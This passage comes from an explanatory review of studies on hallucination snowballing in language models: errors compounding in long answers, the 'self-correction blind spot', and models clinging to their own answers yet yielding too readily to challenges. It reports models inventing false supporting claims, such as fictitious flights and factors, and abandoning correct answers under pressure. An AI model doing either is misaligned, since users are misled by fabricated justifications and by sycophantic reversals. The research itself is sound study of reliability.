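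The experiment shows that a model's error rate can depend on its past errors even when the task gives it everything it needs. It doesn't show how much one early mistake matters, because a single wrong "no" at the start of a reply is much weaker evidence of a pattern of errors than dozens of wrong totals.

With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the correct result and rely less on the most likely continuation. The software also removes the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning the researchers read for new turns didn't refer back to previous answers. Armstrong tested Qwen3 models only with thinking off, so the models in those tests might behave differently with it on.

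### From one unsupported claim to the next

Chakrabarti looked for the same effect in long factual answers. Qwen3 models of four sizes wrote about a wide range of topics with thinking off. Claude then split the answers into individual claims and used web searches to label each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared how often a claim was unsupported depending on the claim just before it. The table covers only answers that contained both kinds of claim:

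| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti emphasises that the ratio rises with model size, but from the 1.7B model upwards the difference between the two error rates barely changes. The ratio keeps rising mainly because larger models make fewer errors after a supported claim. The smallest model's ratio couldn't have been higher than 1.35, because its error rate after a supported claim was already 74%. In a smaller rerun with greedy decoding, the ratio was above 1 for every model but peaked at 2.14 for the 4B model and fell to 1.66 for the 8B.

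A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since some topics are harder than others. Leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong reduces this problem without removing it. Imagine two long answers of equal length, one with 20% of its claims unsupported and the other with 80%, in which no claim affects another. Both are mixed, so neither would be left out. Across the two answers, 68% of the claims that follow an unsupported claim are unsupported, compared with 32% of those that follow a supported one. The ratio is 2.1, higher than any in the table.

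Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were generating text. A larger model scored the possible next tokens, and the procedure made tokens less likely when the two models' disagreement on them was far from its average. This cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. When Chakrabarti applied it only to the words between one unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21% to 60% of second errors. The experiment shows that the choice of words after an error affects what comes next. But the first error stayed in the text, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it, and the corrections relied on a more capable model.

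### Do larger models really become less reliable?

Chakrabarti's paper opens with the statement "Bigger language models are less reliable." The basis for this is how error rates change between the beginning and end of an answer. For biographies, Chakrabarti reports the share of unsupported claims at the start and its relative increase by the end. Multiplying the two gives the share at the end:

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end |
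|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% |

The largest model's error rate has by far the steepest relative increase. But at the end of its answers, it still makes less than half as many unsupported claims as the smallest model makes at the beginning, so it is the better choice of the two for a biography. The smallest model's error rate hardly rises because it starts at 97% and could increase by at most about 3% in relative terms.

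Relative increases are also very sensitive to the starting point. In a simpler straight-line fit in the paper's appendix, Qwen3-32B starts at 20.3% and rises by 110.1% to 42.7%. The end point is almost the same, but the relative increase is less than half as large. Even so, larger models make fewer errors overall, and their answers still get noticeably worse towards the end.

### Running out of facts

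Answers could get worse towards the end even if no error led to another, because a model may use up its most reliable facts first and be left with less certain details. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this explanation against error propagation by having GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. About 94.5% of the facts were correct when they asked for 100 words, compared with 90.5% when they asked for 500.

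Zhao and colleagues first checked whether errors cluster within each biography. The correlation between one fact being wrong and the next being wrong was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for facts further apart. They call this effect weak and short-lived.

This correlation looks less weak when converted to the error rates in Chakrabarti's table. It is roughly the error rate after a wrong claim minus the error rate after a correct one. If 10% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means an error rate of about 19% after a wrong fact and 9% after a correct one, a ratio of about 2.1. Converted the other way, Chakrabarti's result for Qwen3-8B would be a correlation of about 0.21. The two papers seem to contradict each other partly because one reports a correlation and the other a ratio. Some of the clustering of errors in both may also come from how they split up text, since one false sentence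 can produce two unsupported claims in a row.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the first sentence of each biography to make it false, for example by moving an actor's birth date by a day and a year, and had GPT-4o write the rest again. This is the kind of experiment that can show cause and effect:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening, facts correct | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
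| False opening, facts correct | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The false opening had almost no effect on the rest of the biography. But the change was mild, because most of the facts in the altered sentences were still correct. The model also doesn't need to defend a wrong birth date. It can still list the actor's films accurately, but it cannot give true factors after calling a prime number composite. The result is good evidence against a general spread of errors through GPT-4o's biographies, but it provides little evidence about false claims made to justify a wrong answer.

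Zhao and colleagues also ruled out the length of the preceding text as the main reason. They asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on early life. The career section's accuracy fell only from 92.50% to 92.26% as the early-life section grew from about 100 to 400 words.

Finally, they compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. The replies covering two topics were more accurate for every pair they tried. For early life and career, 88.27% of facts were correct, compared with 86.02% when GPT-4o wrote 400 words about each topic separately. Because all the replies were the same length, this supports the idea that the model runs out of reliable facts about a topic. The gains ranged from 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points, which is sizeable relative to the overall four-point drop between short and long biographies.

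Running out of facts is therefore the better-supported explanation for the decline in GPT-4o's long biographies, and it could account for much of the rise in errors that Chakrabarti measured. It cannot explain Sinha and colleagues' results, because the prompt contained every number their models needed. It also doesn't explain the invented flights in Zhang and colleagues' test, because the model was given the full list of flights.

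### Errors passed from one model to another

A similar problem arises when several models work in sequence and each relies on the previous one's text. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 wrong figures at the first stage of a four-stage system for writing financial reports. GPT-4o spotted 72.0% of them at that stage but only 50.9% in the final text, after the later stages had worked them into calculations and prose.

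## Why models miss in their own text errors they catch elsewhere

A model that opens with a wrong answer could still avoid a snowballed claim by retracting the answer. Models seldom do this, even when they can correct the same mistake in someone else's text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) named this failure the *self-correction blind spot* and offered it as an explanation of the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found. It can be only part of the explanation, because it would account for GPT-4 not retracting its wrong answer that 9677 is composite, but not for GPT-4 writing false factors.

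### The same mistake in two turns

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Tsui used these markers to attribute the same error to either the model or the user. In one example, the user asked for 1 + 1, and the model's turn already contained "The answer is 3". The model had to continue from there, and it ended its turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied that the answer was 2.

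Tsui assembled three sets of errors. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school maths problems with solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems with real mistakes by a language model. A model succeeded if its final answer was right. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the replies, and it and two other models all agreed on 95.0% of a sample of 238.

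The blind spot is the share of a model's successes that disappears when the error moves from the user's turn to the model's:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in model's turn) / *P*(correct | error in user's turn).

On GSM8K-SC, the 14 open non-reasoning models that Tsui tested reached the right answer 88.1% of the time on average when the error was the user's, and 18.3% when it was in their own turn. The blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.183/0.881 = 0.792, or 79.2%. The same calculation for all three sets gives:

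| | Correct, error in user's turn | Correct, error in model's turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 67.7% |

These three figures average 64.0%. Tsui's published mean is 64.5%, presumably because it averages the blind spots of individual models.

Because the formula is a ratio, it doesn't show how many errors a model can correct at all. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 88.9% on PRM800K-SC, but it reached the right answer for only 18.1% of those problems even when the error was the user's. The mean also covers very different models. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off corrected 0.4%.

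Outsiders can't write the beginning of a reply for most closed models, so Tsui could test only two, both from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 answered 99.7% of the trivial questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn, but only 42.7% when it was in the model's own turn. The effect also appeared outside maths, with four open models showing an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic puzzles and questions about tracking shuffled objects.

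### A reply that already looks finished

The same error leaves the model with a different task depending on whose turn contains it. When the error is in the user's message, the model still has a question to answer, and it can ignore the 3 and work out 1 + 1. When the error is in the model's own turn, the question already has an answer, and the most probable next token may be the marker that ends the turn.

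Tsui acknowledges that the speaker's role and the position in the conversation change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The name "blind spot" may therefore mislead, because it suggests that the model checks its own text and misses the error, when some of these models may never have checked at all.

To find out what differs inside the model, Tsui recorded the activations *h* of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the error and averaged the difference between the two versions over *N* problems:

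*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*h*(model's turn) − *h*(user's turn)).

Subtracting this direction from the activations while a model processes an error in its own turn makes them more like the activations for a user's error. When Tsui did this at one token in one layer, Llama's success rate on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at a steering strength of 3 and to 31.4% at a strength of 5. Steering with a random direction of the same size gave 1.9% and 2.8% at those strengths, and adding the original direction reduced the rate to almost zero. The direction therefore affects whether the model corrects itself, but even the best result is less than half the 65.2% that Llama achieved with the user's errors.

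The direction from GSM8K-SC also worked on the other two sets, except for Qwen on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was small and steering did no better than the random direction. Llama's success rate on those questions rose from 13.6% to 48.6% at a steering strength of 3, then fell to 27.3% at 5. At that strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if the text so far had been a message from a user. This fits the idea that the direction represents whose turn it is, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that a model corrects more when starting a reply than when finishing one.

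### What "Wait" does

Adding the word "Wait" after the error worked better than steering and required no access to the model's activations. Average success with errors in the model's own turn rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 20.0% to 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. Tsui calculates that this reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait" on the two maths sets.

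A reply can hardly stop at "Wait", so the word prompts the model to continue when nothing else does. It also tends to precede second thoughts in ordinary text. Tsui tested whether "Wait" shifts the model's activations along the direction *d* and found very little shift, equivalent to a steering strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, so there are evidently at least two ways to get a model to reconsider.

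Every item in these sets contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Of the 286 trivial questions, 142 have only two possible answers, so a model that always reversed itself would get all of those right. Reversal cannot explain the improvement on the maths sets, where the model has to find the right number.

### Corrections in the training data

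Ye and colleagues had suggested that models seldom correct themselves because few people publish their corrections. Tsui looked for evidence in the data that developers use for fine-tuning, by counting words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in each example:

| Training set | Median count | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 |
| OpenHermes2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Infinity-Instruct-7M | 0 | 1 |
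| UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 |
| Tulu3 mixture | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 170 | 278 |

The last two sets consist of working written by reasoning models. The contrast is striking, but it exaggerates the difference in how often writers correct themselves, because the counts are per example and reasoning models write far longer texts. "But" and "However" also have many uses other than correction.

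Fine-tuning experiments give stronger evidence because they change the training data and measure the result. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts, each no more than 1,024 tokens long, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, apparently because it had picked up a general habit of reconsidering.

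Part of the 76.0% comes from a less welcome change. After fine-tuning, the model did better with errors in its own turn but worse with the user's errors on two of the three sets:

| | User's turn, before | User's turn, after | Model's turn, before | Model's turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

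The blind spot shrinks when the "user's turn" rate falls, even if the model corrects no more of its own errors. If that rate had stayed the same on GSM8K-SC, the blind spot after training would have been 44%, not the reported 35%. Correction in the model's own turn still improves by a large amount on every set, so the conclusion that training data affects self-correction is still justified.

Reasoning models, which train on large amounts of such material, have small blind spots in Tsui's tests. Sometimes the blind spot is negative, meaning that the model does slightly better with errors in its own turn than with errors elsewhere. QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" in 72.5% of the GSM8K-SC problems. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% success across the three sets with thinking off and 84.3% with thinking on. Adding "Wait" raised the thinking-off average to 86.8%, so the model was already able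 to correct these errors in that mode, at least on problems this easy.

### Errors the models really made

Readers can easily take the 64.5% to mean that models overlook about two-thirds of the errors they make. Tsui warns against this, because the errors were planted. The result for natural errors gets much less attention. Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had given in two existing benchmarks, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and presented each to the same model as the user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases:

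| Model | Kind of error | Number of errors | Put right when shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Maths (ProcessBench) | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths (ProcessBench) | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths (ProcessBench) | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual (RewardBench 2) | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual (RewardBench 2) | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths (RewardBench 2) | 138 | 4.3% |

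Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they appeared in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own errors from ProcessBench. Very hard problems explain only a little of this gap, since leaving out the two most difficult sources in ProcessBench raises the second figure to just 12.5%.

Most of the gap probably comes from which problems end up in each set. If a model can solve 90 of 100 school maths problems and an error is planted in all 100, it can correct about 90 of them. But its natural errors all come from the 10 problems it couldn't solve. Planted errors therefore test a model mostly on problems within its abilities, unlike natural errors. Tsui deliberately selected problems this way because the benchmark is meant to separate failing to use an ability from not having it.

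Models might also treat planted errors differently from natural ones. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), software secretly replaced a word in a model's answer while the model was writing it. Qwen2.5-72B found "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week and apologised for it as its own mistake, whereas Qwen2.5-14B blamed a similar oddity on the user's question. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated incorrect code more generously when it appeared in their own turn, and that the effect was strongest for code they had really written. If that carries over to other kinds of text, tests with planted errors overstate how many mistakes a model can correct and understate how lenient it is towards its own.

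### Why the 2023 figures were so much higher

In the 2023 test by Zhang and colleagues, models rejected between 67% and 94% of the claims they had made in support of wrong answers. The figures in Tsui's test were much lower, at 4.3% to 10.8%, but those models had to get the original question right, whereas Zhang's only had to reject a false claim.

The claims in the 2023 test were also unusually easy to check. A wrong step in a long maths solution may be as hard to check as it was to get right, and a model that gets a historical fact wrong will often get it wrong again in a new conversation. Tsui's models saw the whole faulty solution again, which could have misled them. Some of the rejections in the 2023 test may have been guesses.

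Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 ordinary questions wrongly. If the rates from 2023 and 2024 applied, between 13 and 19 of those answers would contain a claim the model would reject when asked. At Tsui's rates for natural errors, the model could correct only one or two of the 20 if they came from a user. The true number of snowballed answers is probably closer to this lower estimate. It could be higher because a model may recognise a false claim without being able to solve the problem, or lower because many wrong answers include no supporting claim that could snowball.

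Tsui describes the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that models had the knowledge to catch. This is a little too strong, because a model that solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten would correct about 10% of its failures just by trying again, even with no blind spot. Asking each question again from scratch, without showing the error, would have shown how much of the figure comes from second attempts. The three models are also small and date from 2024, so the numbers may be quite different for leading models of 2026.

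Most errors in ordinary use probably reflect what a model doesn't know or can't do, with only a minority being snowballed claims. These should be most common where a question requires an immediate answer and the supporting claim is easy to check.

### Stubborn with its own answer, quick to yield to others

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested models on their own answers rather than on planted errors. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and it was right about three-quarters of the time. They then showed it advice from a second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The researchers had invented the second model, so they could make its advice agree, disagree or offer no opinion.

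In one experiment, Gemma saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. This can't be done with people, who remember what they said. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When Gemma could see its answer and received no advice, it never changed it.

Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it gave the model no new evidence about the city. The effect also appeared when Gemma didn't need to recall facts from training. In a test with invented cities, where the prompt listed every latitude, Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

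The researchers then told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. The difference vanished, and Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. Seeing the answer would influence a sensible reasoner more when it came from another model, because only then would it be a second opinion.

To check that Gemma wasn't just copying its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. Tsui's models corrected only 49.9% of equally trivial errors in their own turn. The models and questions differ, but Kumaran and colleagues had also explicitly asked for a final answer in a new turn. This supports the suspicion that part of the blind spot Tsui found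 comes from models not being prompted to look again.

Gemma was also far too easily swayed by disagreement. Suppose a model has confidence *c* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

*c*(1 − *a*) / (*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*).

With *c* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.7, the updated confidence is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so the model should lose some confidence but keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice on average moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a shift of that size would take the model's confidence from 0.8 to 0.37, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

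An adviser that is right half the time on a question with two options is no better than a coin toss, so a model should ignore it. Gemma went along with such an adviser more often than not unless its own confidence was above about 0.77. Even when Gemma could see its first answer, it overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0, after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer. GPT-4o also stuck to visible answers and overweighted opposing advice. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence.

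A model can tend both to stick to its own answer and to give that answer up too easily when challenged. Which tendency prevails depends partly on whether anyone objects. Nobody objects while the model is writing a single reply, so only the first tendency has any effect. If a user objects afterwards, the model may correct an error, but it may also abandon a correct answer.

These experiments don't show snowballing itself. Gemma replied with a single letter and gave no justification, and since most of its first answers were right, keeping them was often the better choice.

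### When the counterargument is the model's own

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Flips?* that it matters who wrote the argument against a model's first answer, which it shouldn't much if models were simply loyal to that answer. They had seven models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, sometimes with a note that the model itself had written it in an earlier session.

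Without the note, the models gave up their correct answer 48.7% of the time on average, ranging from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The note raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. The increase was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 points), whose rate was already near 100%, and largest for Qwen3.5-4B (18.7 points). GPT-5.1's rate rose from 23.4% to 30.4%.

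This looks like the reverse of what Kumaran and colleagues found, since treating a text as its own made Gemma change its answer less. The two results are compatible if models give extra weight to words they treat as their own. Those words were the first answer in the latitude experiment, but in *Who Flips?* they also included the argument against that answer.

The 7.1 points can be read more charitably, since someone who learns that they once reasoned their way to a different answer has some reason to doubt their current one. But the note was misleading because it didn't mention that the researchers had instructed the model to argue for the wrong option.

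Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only answers that were correct to begin with, and switched reasoning off, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would drop a wrong answer more readily if the correction appeared to be its own. Models are much harder to talk out of a correct answer when they can check the argument for themselves. Averaged over models and conditions, the flip rate was 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in questions about moral disputes.

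The studies disagree about what makes a model treat text as its own. Telling Gemma and the models in *Who Flips?* who had written the text was enough to change their behaviour. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements made little difference, and that behaviour depended on whether the text was in the model's own turn and whether the model had really written it. Tsui varied only the turn in which the text appeared. The separate-question test moves the claim into the user's turn, removes any sign that the model wrote it and deletes the wrong answer the claim supported, so if the model then rejects the claim, we can't tell which change was responsible.

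## Answering first compared with reasoning first

A model that reasons before answering can use all of its reasoning to choose the answer. If it answers "no" first and then writes twenty lines of correct arithmetic, the arithmetic cannot change that answer unless the model retracts it. Reasoning first should therefore produce fewer wrong answers, and so fewer opportunities for snowballing.

### What a model can compute in one pass

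To produce a token, a transformer passes the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once and passes its results to the next. The model can therefore do many computations in parallel, but the number of sequential steps per token is fixed, however long the question is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which turns several yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. A threshold gate outputs "yes" when at least a set number of its inputs are "yes". The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the depth does not grow. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates feeding into one another.

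Merrill and Sabharwal proved that any problem a transformer can decide in one pass is in TC⁰, assuming the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the text's length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results for transformers without written reasoning put them in this class.

Graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, probably lies outside TC⁰. The obvious method follows one link after another, so longer routes need more consecutive steps. If circuits of fixed depth could solve this problem for networks of every size, then every problem that a computer can solve with a very small working memory would also be in TC⁰, which most complexity theorists doubt.

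Writing gets round the limit because each new token brings another pass, and that pass can build on everything the model has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let *n* be the length of the question and *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model writes before answering. TIME(*t*(*n*)) stands for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) for those that some transformer can solve after writing *t*(*n*) tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right-hand side,

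TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²).

The left half means that a transformer can imitate the computer by writing one token for each of the computer's steps. The proof of this half assumes a slightly idealised transformer. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of *n*, writing them adds very little to what the model can compute. If the number grows in proportion to *n*, the model can keep track of a state that changes with each word of the input. About *n*² tokens are enough to work out whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links, such as the flights in the 2023 test.

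An answer-first reply can contain as many tokens as a reasoning-first reply, and so involve as many forward passes, but the model does most of them after it has committed to an answer.

### Why the theory explains less than it seems to

The 2022 result that Zhang and colleagues used to explain why GPT-4 guessed is asymptotic. It shows that a transformer of a given depth must fail on connectivity once the network is large enough, but that size may be far beyond the 14 cities in the flight questions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 32 layers are enough for networks of up to 128 points and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion.

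The flight questions are even easier than that suggests, because no route in them is longer than two flights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that small transformers with *L* layers, trained only to judge whether points in a graph are connected, could do so reliably across distances of up to about 3^*L* links, or about nine links for two layers. A large model has enough layers to answer the flight questions in one pass in principle, so GPT-4 failed because of what it had learned to do in one pass, not because of a mathematical barrier.

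The argument for primes is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues argue that primality testing can't be in TC⁰ unless a computer could also do it with very little working memory, which they consider unlikely. Their argument again concerns numbers of unlimited size. A number below 20,000 is prime if none of the 34 primes up to 139 divides it, and a model could in principle test all 34 at the same time.

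The senator questions depend on recalling who represented a state and where each of those people studied, so they aren't sequential in this sense. The theoretical argument in the 2023 paper covers only the flight and prime questions. Yet GPT-4 got 87% of the senator questions wrong when it answered first and none wrong when it reasoned first, so the single-pass limit can't be the only reason that order matters. Perhaps writing down a senator's name makes it easier for the model to recall where that senator studied, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

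### What newer models manage without written reasoning

Measurements are more useful than theory for questions of ordinary size. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks and tests how well models do without writing any reasoning. It expresses a model's ability as the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Redwood studies this for safety reasons, because developers can't easily monitor reasoning that a model never writes down.

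Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, provide a direct comparison for three commercial models. They told each model to state its final answer immediately, once with hidden thinking switched off and once with it set to low. The questions, the three worked examples in the prompt and the temperature were the same both times. The table gives the share of correct answers on AMC 12, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

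| | AMC 12, thinking off | AMC 12, thinking on | GSM8K, thinking off | GSM8K, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 57.9% | 48.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15.5% | 79.3% | 52.6% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 43.8% | 60.6% | 90.9% |

These models can solve about half of the school problems without reasoning first, although most of those problems take several steps. On the competition problems, which are harder, they are usually wrong unless they reason first. Reasoning first lowers GPT-5.4 Mini's error rate on these problems from 84.5% to 20.7%. It helps less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it raises the same model's accuracy from 43.8% to 65.1%, presumably because some of the difficulty is knowing the science.

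All three are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and stronger ones may do better without thinking. Still, this is better evidence for the value of reasoning first than any of the 2023 results, because the researchers changed only one setting.

### "Let's think step by step"

When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made no mistakes on the senator questions. GPT-3.5 got 2 of the 500 prime questions and 139 of the 500 flight questions wrong, while GPT-4 got 37 prime questions and 21 flight questions wrong. LLaMA-2-70B's mean error rate barely changed, from 66.67% to 66.87%.

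The next table counts the replies with a snowballed claim, out of 500 for each set of questions:

| | Flights | Primes | Senators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, direct prompt | 396 | 125 | 98 | 619 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 123 | 0 | 0 | 123 |
| GPT-4, direct prompt | 417 | 346 | 323 | 1,086 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 20 | 35 | 0 | 55 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, direct prompt | 474 | 215 | 257 | 946 |
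| LLaMA-2-70B, step by step | 427 | 313 | 197 | 937 |

Prompting GPT-4 to reason first on primes cut the number of snowballed replies from 346 to 35, while the share of wrong answers that snowballed went from 92.5% to 94.6%. The prompt prevented most of the wrong answers but did not visibly reduce snowballing among those that remained.

Nearly all of the rise in GPT-4's mean snowballing rate, from 87.03% when it answered first to 94.90% when it reasoned first, comes from the senator questions dropping out of the average. Their rate had been only 74.3%, and GPT-4 made no errors on them when it reasoned first, which left no rate to calculate. On flights and primes together, GPT-4 rejected its own claim in 763 of 816 wrong replies (93.5%) when it answered first and 55 of 58 (94.8%) when it reasoned first. With only 58 errors, the underlying rate for reasoning first could easily be anywhere from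 86% to 98%. These results show no sign that reasoning first changed the rate in either direction.

The researchers also had to count errors differently, because step-by-step replies have no fixed layout. They read each reply, looked for a claim that supported an earlier false statement, and asked the model about that claim separately. The earlier statement no longer had to be the answer, since a mistake partway through the working could lead to further false claims just as a wrong initial "no" did. In one flight question, GPT-3.5 wrote in its third step that there were three flights out of city E, when there were only two. It then invented a third flight, from E to C, to match that count, and continued its route through C. When asked separately, it agreed that no such flight existed.

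### Right answers from a short search

The three sets of questions make reasoning first look more effective than it is, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. In all three, the right answer is the one a model reaches when it fails to find a factor, a matching senator or a route. A model that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors will call all 500 numbers prime and be right every time. One that recalls only two or three senators from a state and finds no match will also be right every time. Under the direct prompt, the models' opening guesses mostly gave the opposite answer.

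The low error rates don't show that the models searched thoroughly. In the 2023 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues mention that step-by-step replies sometimes reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, as a careless search would. Such replies can also contain false claims, but the snowballing rate excludes them because it covers only wrong answers. Including composite numbers with large factors, real senators and connected pairs of cities would have shown how much of the improvement was genuine. The newer results from Sin and colleagues don't have this weakness, because competition problems have different numerical answers.

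Step-by-step prompting had mixed results for LLaMA-2. It reduced errors on flights from 487 to 436 and on senators from 265 to 200, but raised errors on primes from 248 to 367. The extra steps may have given a weak model more chances to make a mistake, such as a false division partway through that leads it to call a prime composite. The published results for LLaMA-2 are only totals, so they can't confirm this.

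### Three questions in one

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the prompt worked so well because the questions were simple, so they wrote harder versions that ask about three things at once. A model might have to say which of three states ever had a senator who went to a certain university, or check three pairs of cities for connecting flights. They again added "Let's think step by step" and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

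| | Flights | Primes | Senators | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, error rate | 98.2% | 42.8% | 39.6% | 60.20% |
| GPT-3.5, snowballing rate | 98.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 66.53% |
| GPT-4, error rate | 40.0% | 70.4% | 60.2% | 56.87% |
| GPT-4, snowballing rate | 85.5% | 79.3% | 68.4% | 77.73% |

On average, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got more than half of the questions wrong, and over 65% of those errors snowballed. The paper describes this error rate as "across the board", but GPT-3.5 got fewer than half of the prime and senator questions wrong, and GPT-4 got fewer than half of the flight questions wrong.

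Some increase in errors was bound to happen, because a reply with three parts has three chances to go wrong. If each part fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *e*)³.

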